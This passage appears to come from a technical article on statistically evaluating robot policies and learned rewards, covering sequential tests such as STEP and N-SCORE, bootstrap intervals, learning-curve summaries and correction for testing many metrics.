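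On a towel-folding task, two policies were tested 50 times each and succeeded in 56% and 92% of trials. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the planned maximum. In another experiment, it could not distinguish success rates of 59% and 68%, or 68% and 76%, after 100 trials of each policy. The researchers estimate that detecting gaps of this size would require a planned maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

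STEP handles only success and failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also accepts partial credit or any other score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with a stake X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\right]$$

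Here r is each policy's score and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake at risk. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can stop at 20 and declare the new policy better with at most that error rate. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each trial in which the new policy succeeds and the other fails multiplies the stake by 1.5, so eight such wins without a loss bring it above 20. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results arrive.

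Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed. On five real-robot tasks from the Toyota study, with a maximum of 500 trials in total, STEP needed 376 trials using success alone, while N-SCORE needed 286 using the share of subtasks completed. On two of the tasks, the policies could not be separated by success within 50 trials each, but they could be separated by partial credit after 29 and 36.

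When partial credit is used to evaluate learned rewards, a policy that never finishes the task can score higher than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that always carries the cup to the box and hovers there makes more progress on average than one that succeeds half the time and otherwise never moves. Progress should therefore supplement the success rate, and it must be measured without using the learned reward.

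Both methods assume that trials are independent and that conditions don't change. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gap, because testing is most likely to end when luck favours the leader. Both methods also compare only two particular policies. Evaluators could compare two rewards by training a new policy on each reward in every round and using the policies' success rates as the scores. But if one reward led by 13 percentage points in every round, the stake would take 25 rounds to reach 20, even with ξ at its maximum.

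### Summarising a handful of training runs

With only a few training runs, the average success rate is very uncertain. Suppose three policies trained on the same reward succeed in 50%, 60% and 85% of their trials. The mean is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval, based on the t distribution, extends 45 percentage points either side. With the same spread, the margin would be 22 points for five runs and 13 for ten.

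A bootstrap interval doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. A program draws a new set of runs from the measured ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The program should resample everything the conclusion is meant to generalise over. If the conclusion is about new fits of a reward, the program should first resample the fitted rewards and then the training runs within each. Resampling only the trials of one policy leaves out the variation between fitted rewards and between training runs.

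Resampling thousands of times doesn't make up for having too few runs. Resampling the three runs above with replacement can produce only ten distinct sets, and the resulting bootstrap interval of 50% to 85% exactly matches the range of the data and is far too narrow.

Lee and colleagues summarise their ten runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For eight runs with success rates of 0%, 5%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, the mean is 55% and the interquartile mean is 67.5%. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one unusually lucky or unlucky run. But it would be the same if the two worst policies had reached 55%, so it does not show that a quarter of the runs failed almost completely. As with fresh policies, the evaluator should report every run as well.

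### Summarising a learning curve

Evaluators also have to reduce each run's learning curve to a single number. Here are two invented curves, measured at five equally spaced points in training.

| Reward | 20% of training | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The usual summaries disagree about which reward is better:

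| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 60% | 80% | B |
| Best checkpoint | 85% | 80% | A |
| Area under the curve (here, the average of the five points) | 69% | 46% | A |
| Share of training needed to reach 80% | 0.4 | 1.0 | A |
| Final success of at least 80% | no | yes | B |

In practice, too, the ranking of rewards can depend on the measure used. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards learned from videos, each added to the simulator's success signal and an exploration bonus. The paper reports the average final success rate, the share of tasks that end with at least 80% success, the share whose smoothed success rate reaches 80% at any time, and the fraction of the training budget taken to reach that level, counted as 1 for tasks that never reach it. The paper's own reward was best on all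 four measures, but the order of two others on four ManiSkill tasks depended on the measure.

| Reward | Final success | Tasks ending at 80% or more | Tasks ever reaching 80% | Time to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 40.9% | 25% | 50% | 0.66 |
| ReWiND | 55.0% | 0% | 25% | 0.97 |

ReWiND's reward led to higher final success, while VIPER's did better on every other measure. Each of the four tasks accounts for 25%, so a different outcome on one task could erase either lead in the middle columns.

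Thresholds also exaggerate small differences. A policy with a true success rate of 80% will score below 80% in 37% of 20-trial tests. Time to 80% is 1 for both reward B, which reaches 80% at the very end, and a reward that never reaches it.

The best checkpoint's measured success rate is biased upwards if it comes from the same trials used to choose that checkpoint. If a policy's true success rate stays at 60% throughout training, and the evaluator runs 20 trials at each of ten checkpoints, the best result will average about 76%. Choosing that checkpoint is fine, but its reported success rate should come from new trials.

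Final success is the natural choice if the team will use the last policy, and the time taken to reach a threshold matters when each hour of robot practice is expensive. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the learning curves.

### Searching many metrics for one that works

The same caution applies when choosing a metric to replace robot trials. If 67 independent metrics were all unrelated to success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would correlate significantly with it at the 5% level, and on average more than three would.

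Abbas and colleagues calculated 67 metrics from policies' predictions on recorded demonstrations, then checked whether each metric correlated with the policies' success on the real robot. They counted a correlation as reliable only if it came from at least ten policies, kept its sign when any one of them was removed, and remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smallest. With 67 tests and a 5% target, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0007 and the fifth smallest below 0.0037, unless a larger p-value meets its own limit.

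Only five metrics passed, and only for 21 versions of one type of policy on one subtask, plugging in the cable after gripping it. Their correlations with success were between −0.70 and −0.80. All five measured how short, slow or smooth the predicted motion was, and they correlated with each other at 0.82 or more, so they count as one finding. For the same 21 policies, the best validation loss, a standard measure of prediction error, correlated with success at only 0.08. No metric predicted success at gripping the cable.

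These metrics scored policies, not rewards, so smooth predicted motion doesn't indicate whether a learned reward is accurate. But choosing a reward metric carries the same risk, because rank correlations, AUROC and reward distances each come in several versions, and each version can be calculated on several sets of recordings. An evaluator who tries them all should choose the best one using some of the rewards and tasks, then test it on different rewards and tasks.
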